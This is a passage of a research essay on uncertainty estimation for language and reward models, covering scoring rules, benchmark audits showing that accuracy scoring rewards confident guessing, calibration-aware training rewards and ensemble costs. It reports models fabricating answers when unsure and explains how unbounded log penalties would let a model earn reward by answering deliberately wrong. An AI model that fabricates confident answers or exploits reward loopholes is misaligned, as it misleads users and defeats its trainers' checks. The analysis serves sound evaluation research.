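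Experiments suggest that the distinction matters beyond such constructed cases. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, tested a range of methods on data generated by simple neural networks. Some popular Bayesian methods made accurate single predictions but poor joint ones, and the quality of the joint predictions determined how well the methods did on decision tasks. The data were synthetic, and the results are not independent confirmation because the two papers come from largely the same group at DeepMind.

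Researchers also disagree about how much joint scores add in practice. According to Wen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that single-prediction scores almost entirely determine joint ones, and proposed measuring the correlations between predictions instead. Wen and colleagues reply that joint scores, unlike single-prediction scores, guarantee good decisions, and that the proposed alternative works only for numerical outcomes. Both sides could be right, because how much a joint score adds depends on how the test inputs are related. If they have little to do with each other, learning one outcome barely changes the forecast for the next, and a joint score adds almost nothing. It adds much more when the inputs share an unknown cause, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown.

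Reward models probably make correlated errors. A reward model that overrates a certain style may overrate thousands of answers written in that style, and a policy that adopts the style will encounter all those errors together. Separate error bars on each answer would not show that the errors are correlated.

### Scoring a distribution over probabilities

If a network could learn to report its epistemic uncertainty directly, it could provide in one run what an ensemble provides in several. It would output a distribution over possible probabilities of heads, known as a second-order distribution, instead of a single probability. For the fair coin, all the weight would be on 50%. For the coin from the bag, half the weight would be on 0% and half on 100%.

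Researchers have proposed many loss functions for training such networks on ordinary data, in which each input comes with one observed outcome. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman found in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* that existing losses don't reward a network most for reporting its actual uncertainty. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they asked whether any loss of this kind could, and concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper rule.

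The two coins show why. Let $R$ be the distribution a forecaster reports, and let $\bar p$ be the average probability of heads under what the forecaster really believes. The expected loss is

$$\bar p\,L(R,\text{heads}) + (1-\bar p)\,L(R,\text{tails})$$

The forecaster's belief affects this formula only through its average, which is 50% for both coins. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for either coin, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other. No loss function can make "certainly 50%" the only best report for the fair coin and "either 0% or 100%" the only best report for the coin from the bag.

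The word "strictly" matters here. Bengs and colleagues state their theorems more broadly, as ruling out even proper rules under certain conditions on the loss. For two outcomes, however, the Brier score of the reported average appears to meet one of those conditions and is still proper. An honest report minimises it, but so does any dishonest report with the same average, so the rule neither punishes nor rewards honesty about epistemic uncertainty.

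Some losses penalize honest reports of uncertainty. A common design averages an ordinary score over the reported distribution, then adds a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. With the Brier score, the averaged part equals the score of the mean probability plus the variance of the reported distribution. For the coin from the bag, this part gives an honest report an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while falsely reporting certainty that the coin is fair gives only 0.25. The added penalty instead favors a wide spread. How much uncertainty the network reports then depends on the weight the designer gives the penalty, and no weight makes the report reflect the network's actual uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues find a similar problem for numerical predictions, including in a widely followed method called deep evidential regression.

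They trace the difficulty to the data, which contain only outcomes. To check a distribution over probabilities, one would want to observe probabilities. They conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian, starting from a prior (the distribution believed before seeing the data), and that the choice of prior affects how much uncertainty remains afterwards.

The theorem doesn't rule out ensembles, because each member trains on an ordinary loss that can be strictly proper. The members' disagreement may be a good estimate of uncertainty, but training doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to test whether it predicts real errors.

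The argument also doesn't apply to joint predictions of several outcomes from the same source, because the chance of two heads depends on more than the average probability of heads. Alignment researchers could collect such data by asking two people to judge the same pair of answers. The two judges will agree half the time if people are evenly split, but always if everyone has the same preference and the reward model hasn't learned what it is. Wen and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the error of joint predictions approaches the error of the posterior as the number of predicted outcomes grows.

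Other work proposes ways to measure the uncertainty in a second-order distribution once a model has produced one. Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the impossibility result, describes two proposals from 2024 in seminar slides. The first measures how far the distribution is from one with no epistemic uncertainty. The second splits a proper score into an error term and a randomness term, as in the Brier formula above. Neither proposal supplies the missing incentive to report the right distribution.

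A developer can easily overlook these limits, because good scores on single predictions look like evidence that a model's uncertainty reflects the gaps in its knowledge. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) calls this kind of mistake "construct drift," in which researchers compute uncertainty about one thing and use it to support claims about another.

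### From incentives to research choices

The guessing argument fits uncertainty about a model's answers much better than uncertainty about evaluators' scores, where the evidence of neglect is strongest. Reward models aren't graded on tests where "I don't know" is a possible answer. Developers usually fit them to human comparisons with a logarithmic score, which already rewards honest probabilities about which answer people prefer. This training doesn't reward reporting how well founded each probability is, and by the argument of Bengs and colleagues, no new loss on single comparisons would. That theorem could lead a researcher either to abandon the problem or to work on ensembles, priors and repeated judgements instead.

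Kalai and colleagues use leaderboards to connect the mathematics of scoring models' answers to developers' choices. They argue that developers optimise models for the most prominent benchmarks, so a model that honestly reports doubt will look worse than one that guesses confidently, and that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change this. Their proof doesn't establish this claim about how companies behave. A company could compete publicly on accuracy and still measure calibration internally because its customers need it. An academic might study uncertainty precisely because the standard scores ignore it. The strength of the pressure depends on how many important benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and on whether models behave differently when the scoring changes.

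## What benchmark audits and changed scoring show

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology followed up their proof about guessing with an audit of popular benchmarks and an experiment that changed the scoring.

### Ten popular benchmarks

The audit covered ten benchmarks from four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Two of the leaderboards collect existing benchmarks: the Capabilities board of HELM, a large evaluation project, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-source models. They have three benchmarks in common, each counted once in the total. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are benchmarks with their own leaderboards.

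| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice academic questions | None |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice graduate science | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | None intended |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Replying to real users' chats | A little |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 assorted tasks | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
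| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing reported problems in real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | None |

WildBench, the exception, may also favour guessing. Another language model marks each reply out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, which would cover "I don't know". A fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could score higher than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues add that such automated judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which rewards bluffing further.

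They justify their non-random choice of the four leaderboards by the attention the benchmarks get. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's releases and Stanford's 2025 AI Index all reported results on several of them. This is good evidence about what developers advertised in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about everything they measure. The Open LLM Leaderboard also stopped updating that year.

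HELM also includes hundreds of evaluations outside its main board, and some accept "I don't know". Its safety board includes BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim both running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But BBQ still marks each reply right or wrong. A model passes by detecting that the passage lacks the information, without having to estimate how likely its own answer is to be wrong.

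The case against guessing is also weaker for some of the ten benchmarks than for others. If a model's SWE-bench patch is wrong, a programmer who ran the tests would find out within minutes, but a reader has no such test for a wrong date in a biography. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models and publishes rankings, conceded when it launched a benchmark that penalises errors that an attempt that may fail can still be useful in areas such as coding.

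### Two small models that change places

Accuracy scoring can rank the less knowledgeable of two models higher. Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models each question alone, then added an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
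|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini has an accuracy almost five points higher than GPT-5-mini's but makes more than three times as many errors. An earlier post by Kalai and colleagues quoted figures from OpenAI's own testing that show the same pattern. In those tests, o4-mini was correct 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, while the newer model was correct 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

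GPT-5-mini's refusals were also a useful guide to which questions it was likely to get wrong. When it was allowed to decline, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered roughly 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right, a success rate of 9% on the extra questions (assuming its accuracy on the others stayed about the same).

### Answering only when two samples agree

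In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing false answers with four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the first answer stands, and if not, the model abstains. Kalai and colleagues compared the method with the average result of the same two answers taken individually, so luck in sampling affected both sides equally.

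They scored both versions on SimpleQA with and without a penalty for errors. In one condition, the model saw only the question. In the other, the prompt also stated the scoring, which they call an "open rubric". For example, it could say that abstaining would earn half credit, which has the same effect on strategy as deducting a point for each error. The table gives scores per 100 questions. Each number of wrong answers is the difference between the scores on either side of it, so rounding may put it off by one.

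| Model | Method | Correct, scoring unstated | Wrong, scoring unstated | Score with 1-point penalty, unstated | Score with no penalty, stated | Score with 1-point penalty, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 71 | 28 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| | Two-answer check | 61 | 9 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 49 | 44 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| | Two-answer check | 42 | 14 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
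| Grok 4 | One answer | 49 | 47 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| | Two-answer check | 36 | 15 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 37 | 30 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
| | Two-answer check | 34 | 20 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which was already abstaining on about a third of the questions. It also lowered accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, so a developer who picks whichever version scores higher on accuracy, the usual metric, would always reject it.

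A fairly small penalty for wrong answers would reverse that decision. The check removed 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers and 19 of its wrong ones, so it raises the model's score once the penalty per error is a little over half a point. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between a quarter and just over two fifths of a point. These figures are approximate because they come from the rounded table, but all four are well below the one-point penalty in the experiment.

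When the scoring was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, models were told never to abstain, so when a model's two answers conflicted, the researchers had it pick the better one. The gains there, of one or two points, therefore come from having a second try and choosing between the answers rather than from abstaining at the right times. The result still supports the view that a system able to read the scoring can use the same extra computation either to choose a better answer or to decide when to abstain, so a developer no longer has to choose between looking accurate and being careful.

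Telling the models that abstaining earned half credit also raised their penalised scores on single answers, without requiring extra samples. Grok 4 rose from 2 to 22, slightly above its score with the two-answer check and no instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 7 to 14, the same score the check gave it. GPT-5 rose from 5 to 18, below the 28 it scored with the check, and Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points. So some false answers in ordinary use occur because the model has not been told whether to guess, and this share seems to vary a lot between models.

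Instructions didn't make the models calibrated. Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, under which a model should answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% sure. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the two-answer check all four scored below zero at both levels, worse than if they had refused every question. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was high enough would average at least zero, so the losses directly measure overconfidence. Better incentives at test time are of limited use when a model's confidence estimates are wrong.

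The differences between the checked and unchecked versions are far too large to be chance (all had *p*-values below 0.00001), but they come from a limited experiment. Kalai and colleagues, who call it stylised, ran one method on one set of trivia questions with default settings. They did not train a model or study any developer's decisions. The experiment shows that accuracy scoring would count against adopting this method. That companies have rejected such methods for this reason is an inference, although a plausible one given how prominently they publish accuracy figures.

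### What users want from an answer

Stating the scoring rule solves more of the test designer's problem than the user's. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be, and Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rubric are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain perfectly at a stated 75% threshold without learning to infer the threshold that a person asking about a rash has in mind. The researchers suggest that tests with unstated but context-specific penalties could measure whether a model judges the stakes correctly. Someone would then have to decide how much worse a wrong elevator capacity is than a wrong acronym, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

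Users may also prefer a guess. With the two-answer check and no stated scoring, Gemini 3 Pro left about 30 questions in 100 unanswered, compared with 1 before. The lost answers included 10 correct ones. Someone who can verify a date in seconds might well want a guess to start from and would find the checked version worse, while someone pasting the answers into a legal brief would not. The trade-off also depends on limiting the model to answering or abstaining. "It may have been 1853, but I'm not sure" gives both people what they need, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be scored using their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining.

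The check also takes more computation, since it requires two answers and a comparison where the ordinary model gives one answer. Telling a model the stakes takes very little extra computation because it only adds a sentence to the prompt.

### A benchmark that charges for errors

Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 preprint for rescoring the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would be outweighed by all the other benchmarks. Two months later Artificial Analysis launched a separate hallucination test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

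The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only 4 of 40 models scored above zero at launch, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's was 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, so when it didn't know the answer, it usually made one up. It still came first because it answered more questions correctly, 54% compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a hallucination rate of 58%.

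That ranking depends on the size of the penalty. Those percentages imply about 40 wrong answers in 100 for Gemini 3 Pro and 33 for Claude Opus 4.5. With one point off per error, Gemini 3 Pro leads by 3 or 4 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 would lead if the penalty were more than about 1.5 points. A one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and a hospital or a law firm would presumably want a higher one. A single fixed penalty is better than none, but a buyer can't use it to choose a model without some idea of how much harm a wrong answer would do them.

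The leading scores have since risen a long way. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis had Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at 57% but came third with a score of 20, which implies that it got 37% of the questions wrong. In October the firm released a harder version with the easiest questions removed. These are the leaders in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with the shares of correct and wrong answers worked out from the published scores where necessary:

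| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher because it usually abstains when it can't answer correctly. Its hallucination rate is 11%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest, at 4%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% about a year earlier. Google's best-scoring model went from about 40 wrong answers in 100 to about 5, even though most models do worse on the new question set than on the old one. Its accuracy rose only from 54% to 59%, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

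The benchmark may have contributed to this, but customers had complained about fabricated answers long before November 2025, and the published scores can't be used to separate the two influences. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the incentive argument, which holds that developers can't fix the problem because so many tests score accuracy. At least one large developer has largely fixed it for short factual questions, even though most of the tests still score accuracy. Anthropic also reported a net score with a one-point penalty in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, so the measure isn't confined to outside testers.

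### How much the penalty counts

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a headline index, and a model's place in that index gets far more notice than its place on any single test. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index has nine components. AA-Omniscience carries 15% of the total weight, split into 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The methodology lists no separate credit for abstaining in the other eight, most of which award marks for passing a set of tests or matching a reference answer. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects and also carries 15%, the agent may abandon a task it has found impossible, but its instructions forbid doing so "to escape difficulty".

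A late-2026 version of the audit would give much the same result as the original, with one of nine components scoring a wrong answer below an abstention. The difference is that this component counts toward the headline score, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

The formula for that 5% can lower a model's score for answering correctly instead of abstaining. It awards one minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly rather than declines. A model that refuses every question has a rate of zero and would collect all 5 points, more than the 4.5 points for a model that answers everything and gets 45% right. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, which is worth 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 together. If it correctly answered one more question where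 it now abstains, its hallucination rate would rise from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, and its total would fall to 8.35.

The example shows that adding a hallucination measure to an average doesn't automatically produce a sensible incentive, although nobody is likely to train a model to exploit a hundredth of a point. The benchmark's own net score doesn't have this defect, because a correct answer always raises it and a wrong answer always lowers it.

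### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in fields ranging from mathematics to the humanities. Models also report their confidence in each answer, so the leaderboard can list calibration error alongside accuracy. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues found that every model on the leaderboard had accuracy below 30% and most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that answers a fifth of the questions correctly and has a calibration error that large must report roughly 90% confidence on average.

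Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a popular benchmark, has measured uncertainty from the start, which is evidence against the idea that nobody measures it. But models are ranked by accuracy, and the uncertainty score is easy to leave out. When Artificial Analysis added HLE-Diamond, a revised 1,000-question edition, to its index with a 10% weight, it scored only whether the answers were correct.

Kalai and colleagues also object to treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always reports 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all right. They add that in many uses it would be better to withhold an answer than to show it with a low confidence percentage that the reader may ignore.

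The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, addresses only half of this. It penalizes a model that is always right but never confident. However, it gives a perfect score to a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence in every answer, because a proper scoring rule evaluates the stated confidence, not the quality of the answers. Training a model on such a score therefore requires an added reward for correct answers.

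### How training changes calibration

GPT-4 lost much of its calibration in the later stages of training. OpenAI's technical report (2023) puts its expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions at 0.7 percentage points before those stages and 7.4 points after. Some loss of calibration is unavoidable in a narrow sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model trained to stop fabricating should no longer match the statistics of the text it learned from, so it will be "poorly calibrated" as a predictor of text. That doesn't explain GPT-4's result, because its probabilities for the options A to D became worse guides to which option was right.

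Training for reasoning may also make models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing questions that a careful person would decline to answer as put, because they lack a detail, rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or have an answer that has gone out of date. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't remove the problem.

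This fits the incentive argument well, because developers usually train reasoning with accuracy scoring, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This reward also affects the model more directly than a leaderboard, which influences it only through its developers' choices. However, a model could learn to abstain when a question is missing a detail without learning when to abstain on SimpleQA, because the right response to the first kind of question is the same for every model, while the second depends on what the particular model knows.

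Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward. Their model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

which is the usual reward minus a Brier penalty. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out to

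$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting $q = p$. Its expected score is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has 30%. If the model reports these probabilities honestly, the expected scores are 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the first answer would reduce its expected score to 0.20. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which exploits a loophole in the plain Brier score, scores zero.

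Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for proper scoring rules whose penalty is bounded. It fails for the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. If that penalty replaced the Brier one, an honest answer with 30% confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.31 (using natural logarithms), while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still earn zero. The model would therefore learn to give deliberately wrong answers whenever it was unsure.

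They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, ordinary right-or-wrong training left an expected calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, the error was 0.03, at nearly the same accuracy. On mathematics problems, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that the training hadn't included, where ordinary training made it worse. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the *Nature* one that changing what a model is rewarded for changes how well it estimates its own errors, and that at this scale calibration can be improved while reducing accuracy very little.

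The method requires someone to know whether each answer is correct. This is easy for mathematics and trivia but hard for the judgements that alignment researchers worry about most, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a long report is misleading. Those judgements are hard to check because there is no answer key, and researchers use a reward model instead.

### Whether benchmarks steer alignment researchers

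All of this evidence concerns language models' answers and the companies that sell the models. But alignment researchers often write their own tests for behavior such as deceiving overseers or sabotaging a task, and they don't have to grade those tests the way SWE-bench grades patches. None of the ten audited benchmarks measures this kind of behavior.

Academic machine learning provides evidence against the benchmark explanation. Researchers there have had accuracy-based leaderboards for years and are under more pressure to do well on them than alignment researchers are. Yet Woodside and Hendrycks noted in 2022 that calibration is a crowded topic in that field. If accuracy scoring were enough to discourage research on uncertainty, it should have done so in academic machine learning first.

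Benchmarks could still influence alignment research indirectly. Many alignment researchers work at the companies whose models are being ranked, or start from those companies' models and tools. If those models are overconfident, a project on uncertainty has to correct them before it can start, unlike projects on other topics. The extra work may deter some researchers, but nobody seems to have measured it.

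A better candidate explanation is how the field evaluates its own tools. RewardBench (2024), a widely used test of reward models, counts how often a model scores the preferred answer in a pair above the other. A lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of 10, so a model gains nothing from having accurate probabilities. It also has no way to report that a pair is unlike its training data. Researchers who build detectors for deception or sabotage often compare them by how well they rank bad cases above good ones. Halving every probability a detector reports would not change its ranking, so its result would stay the same. Like the leaderboards in the audit, these measures don't reward accurate reports of uncertainty, and they apply to evaluators' scores, where alignment research has most clearly neglected uncertainty.

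But researchers chose these measures themselves and could easily replace them. A team that writes its own test can add a Brier score in an afternoon. If few do, the more likely reason is that they don't expect to use the probabilities, or that getting good ones for a large reward model costs too much.

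## What ensembles and cheaper substitutes cost

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the resources of one, but alignment training as a whole doesn't take five times as much. The requirements for training, memory, computation during use and engineers' time grow by very different amounts.

### Five copies of one reward model

A reward model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB of memory, so an ensemble of five takes up 70 GB. A chip with 80 GB of memory could hold all five, but with little room left for the policy or anything else. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the trade-off: ensembles are slow to train one after another but need a lot of memory to run side by side.

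Training the extra copies takes fairly little computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and reading text without training takes two. A training set of 100,000 comparisons, each between two answers of 500 tokens, contains 100 million tokens. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second can make one training pass over them in about three hours, so five reward models take about 15 chip-hours, which a university laboratory can afford.

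During reinforcement learning, an ensemble of reward models multiplies only the compute used for scoring. For each token, generating text takes two operations per parameter, running a frozen copy of the policy to measure how far the policy has drifted takes two, scoring the result takes two, and updating the policy takes six. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, using five reward models instead of one raises the total from 12 operations per parameter to 20, an increase of 67%. If the policy has 70 billion parameters and the reward models still have 7 billion, the increase is only 8%. The increase in time should be even smaller, because a policy generates one token at a time while a reward model processes a whole answer at once.

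Engineering time is harder to estimate. Preference training determines only the differences between a member's scores, so engineers have to put the members' scores on a common scale before measuring disagreement, for example by subtracting each member's score for a reference answer. Suppose one member gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. Both predict a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, but their raw scores for that answer have a variance of 12.5. Engineers also have to decide how heavily to penalise disagreement and check that the penalty works.

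### Why five members give a rough estimate

Small ensembles also have a statistical price. If the members' scores are independent draws from a bell curve, the variance calculated from $K$ of them has a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

which gives the 71% that Hahami and colleagues report for five members. The error shrinks slowly as members are added:

| Members | Relative error of the variance | Memory at 14 GB each |
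|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 42 GB |
| 5 | 71% | 70 GB |
| 10 | 47% | 140 GB |
| 51 | 20% | 714 GB |
| 201 | 10% | 2,814 GB |

A five-member ensemble's variance estimate is less than half the true variance about 26% of the time. Pessimism subtracts an amount proportional to the estimated variance, so the deduction is less than half what it should be just as often. Training then steers the policy towards answers that still score highly after the deduction, which tend to be ones whose variance the ensemble underestimated.

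The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that members are independent. Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they can share its mistakes no matter how many there are. Pretraining each member separately would help but would take far more compute. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20,000 times as many as in the example above. Pretraining one 7-billion-parameter member on that many tokens would therefore take nearly 60,000 chip-hours instead of three.

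Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity an ensemble loses when its members share part of their training. They trained small language models together, then separately on differently ordered data. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a simple power law. Reward models fine-tuned from one language model separate very late. A cheaper way to get more independent members might be to start from language models that different companies have released. The members wouldn't need a common vocabulary, because reward models produce only a score, but engineers would have to maintain several different systems.

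### The cost of near-exact Bayesian sampling

Ensembles need little compute compared with a close approximation to the full Bayesian posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) computed such an approximation for small networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method samples parameter settings from the posterior by simulating a particle sliding across a surface shaped by their probabilities. Each step requires a pass over the whole training set.

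Their main image classifier was a 20-layer network called ResNet-20-FRN. The standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model is about 26,000 times larger. They also tested a small text network on film reviews. Drawing one posterior sample on 512 of Google's TPUv3 chips took about an hour for the image network and 105 seconds for the text network.

The experiment on the image dataset CIFAR-10 used three simulations of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 samples from each. Every sample took 70,248 steps, and each step was a pass over the data, for a total of more than 60 million passes. Ordinary training took 500 passes, and a very large ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000. The near-exact method needed about 2,400 times as many passes as the ensemble.

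It gave more accurate predictions than the ensemble on both images and text, but it did worse on corrupted images, and with heavy corruption even a single ordinary network beat it. It was only slightly better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.857 and 0.881 on two sets, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector called Mahalanobis, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, scored 0.882 and 0.991.

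Izmailov and colleagues proposed their method as a standard for judging methods that need less compute, not for practical use. Ensembles came closer to that standard than standard variational inference, a common Bayesian approximation. Researchers who lack the compute for the near-exact posterior may therefore lose little when they want to flag unfamiliar inputs, although nobody can run the same comparison on a large reward model.

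### Substitutes that reuse one network

Most substitutes save computing resources by keeping one large network and varying only a small part of it. The table gives rough computing requirements for a 7-billion-parameter reward model scoring 500 tokens of text. I calculated these from parameter counts, assuming the network's last layer represents each answer as a list of 4,096 numbers, as in Meta's Llama models of that size. Actual running times also depend on hardware and software.

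| Method | Total memory | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five full copies | 70 GB | 5 full passes |
| Five low-rank adapters | up to about 14.7 GB | 5 full passes |
| Five heads on a shared backbone | 14 GB | 1 pass, plus almost nothing |
| Bayesian last layer | 14.1 GB | 1 pass, plus 0.0005% |
| Small add-on network, sampled 100 times | 14 GB | 1 pass, plus 0.003% |
| Averaged weights | 14 GB | 1 pass, but no uncertainty estimate |

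Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network. Each head is a final set of weights that turns the network's representation of an answer into a score, and they used the lowest of the three scores. A larger reward model rated the resulting policy about as highly as one trained with three separate models. They trained the shared network for one pass over the data and the separate models for three passes each, or nine in total.

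But the heads may not stay different. If engineers freeze the shared network and train every head to completion on the same data with the usual regularisation, the fitting problem has a single best solution and all the heads converge to it. They then agree, however wrong they are. Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared network as well and relied on different starting points to keep the heads different. Gleave and Irving had earlier found that disagreement between heads on a shared network was only weakly related to actual error. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this finding and suggest that their results differ because the tasks do.

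Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variation. Engineers freeze a large weight matrix, add the product of two thin matrices to it, and train only the thin ones. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and thin matrices of width 8, that means training 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five adapters therefore add very little memory, but each one changes the calculations inside the network, so scoring an answer with all five still takes five full passes.

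Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that randomly initialising the adapters was not enough to give satisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike, since each learns only a small change to the same model. They added a training term that rewards adapters for using different directions in the network's internal space. This makes the members more varied, but the designer has to choose how strongly to encourage disagreement, and disagreement encouraged this way may not be largest where the reward model is most wrong.

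A Bayesian last layer needs no members at all. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, take the last-layer representation $e$ of an answer and compute

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the $e_i$ are the representations of the training answers, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved, and $b$ sets the scale. The result is small if the training data contain many answers that point in the same direction as $e$.

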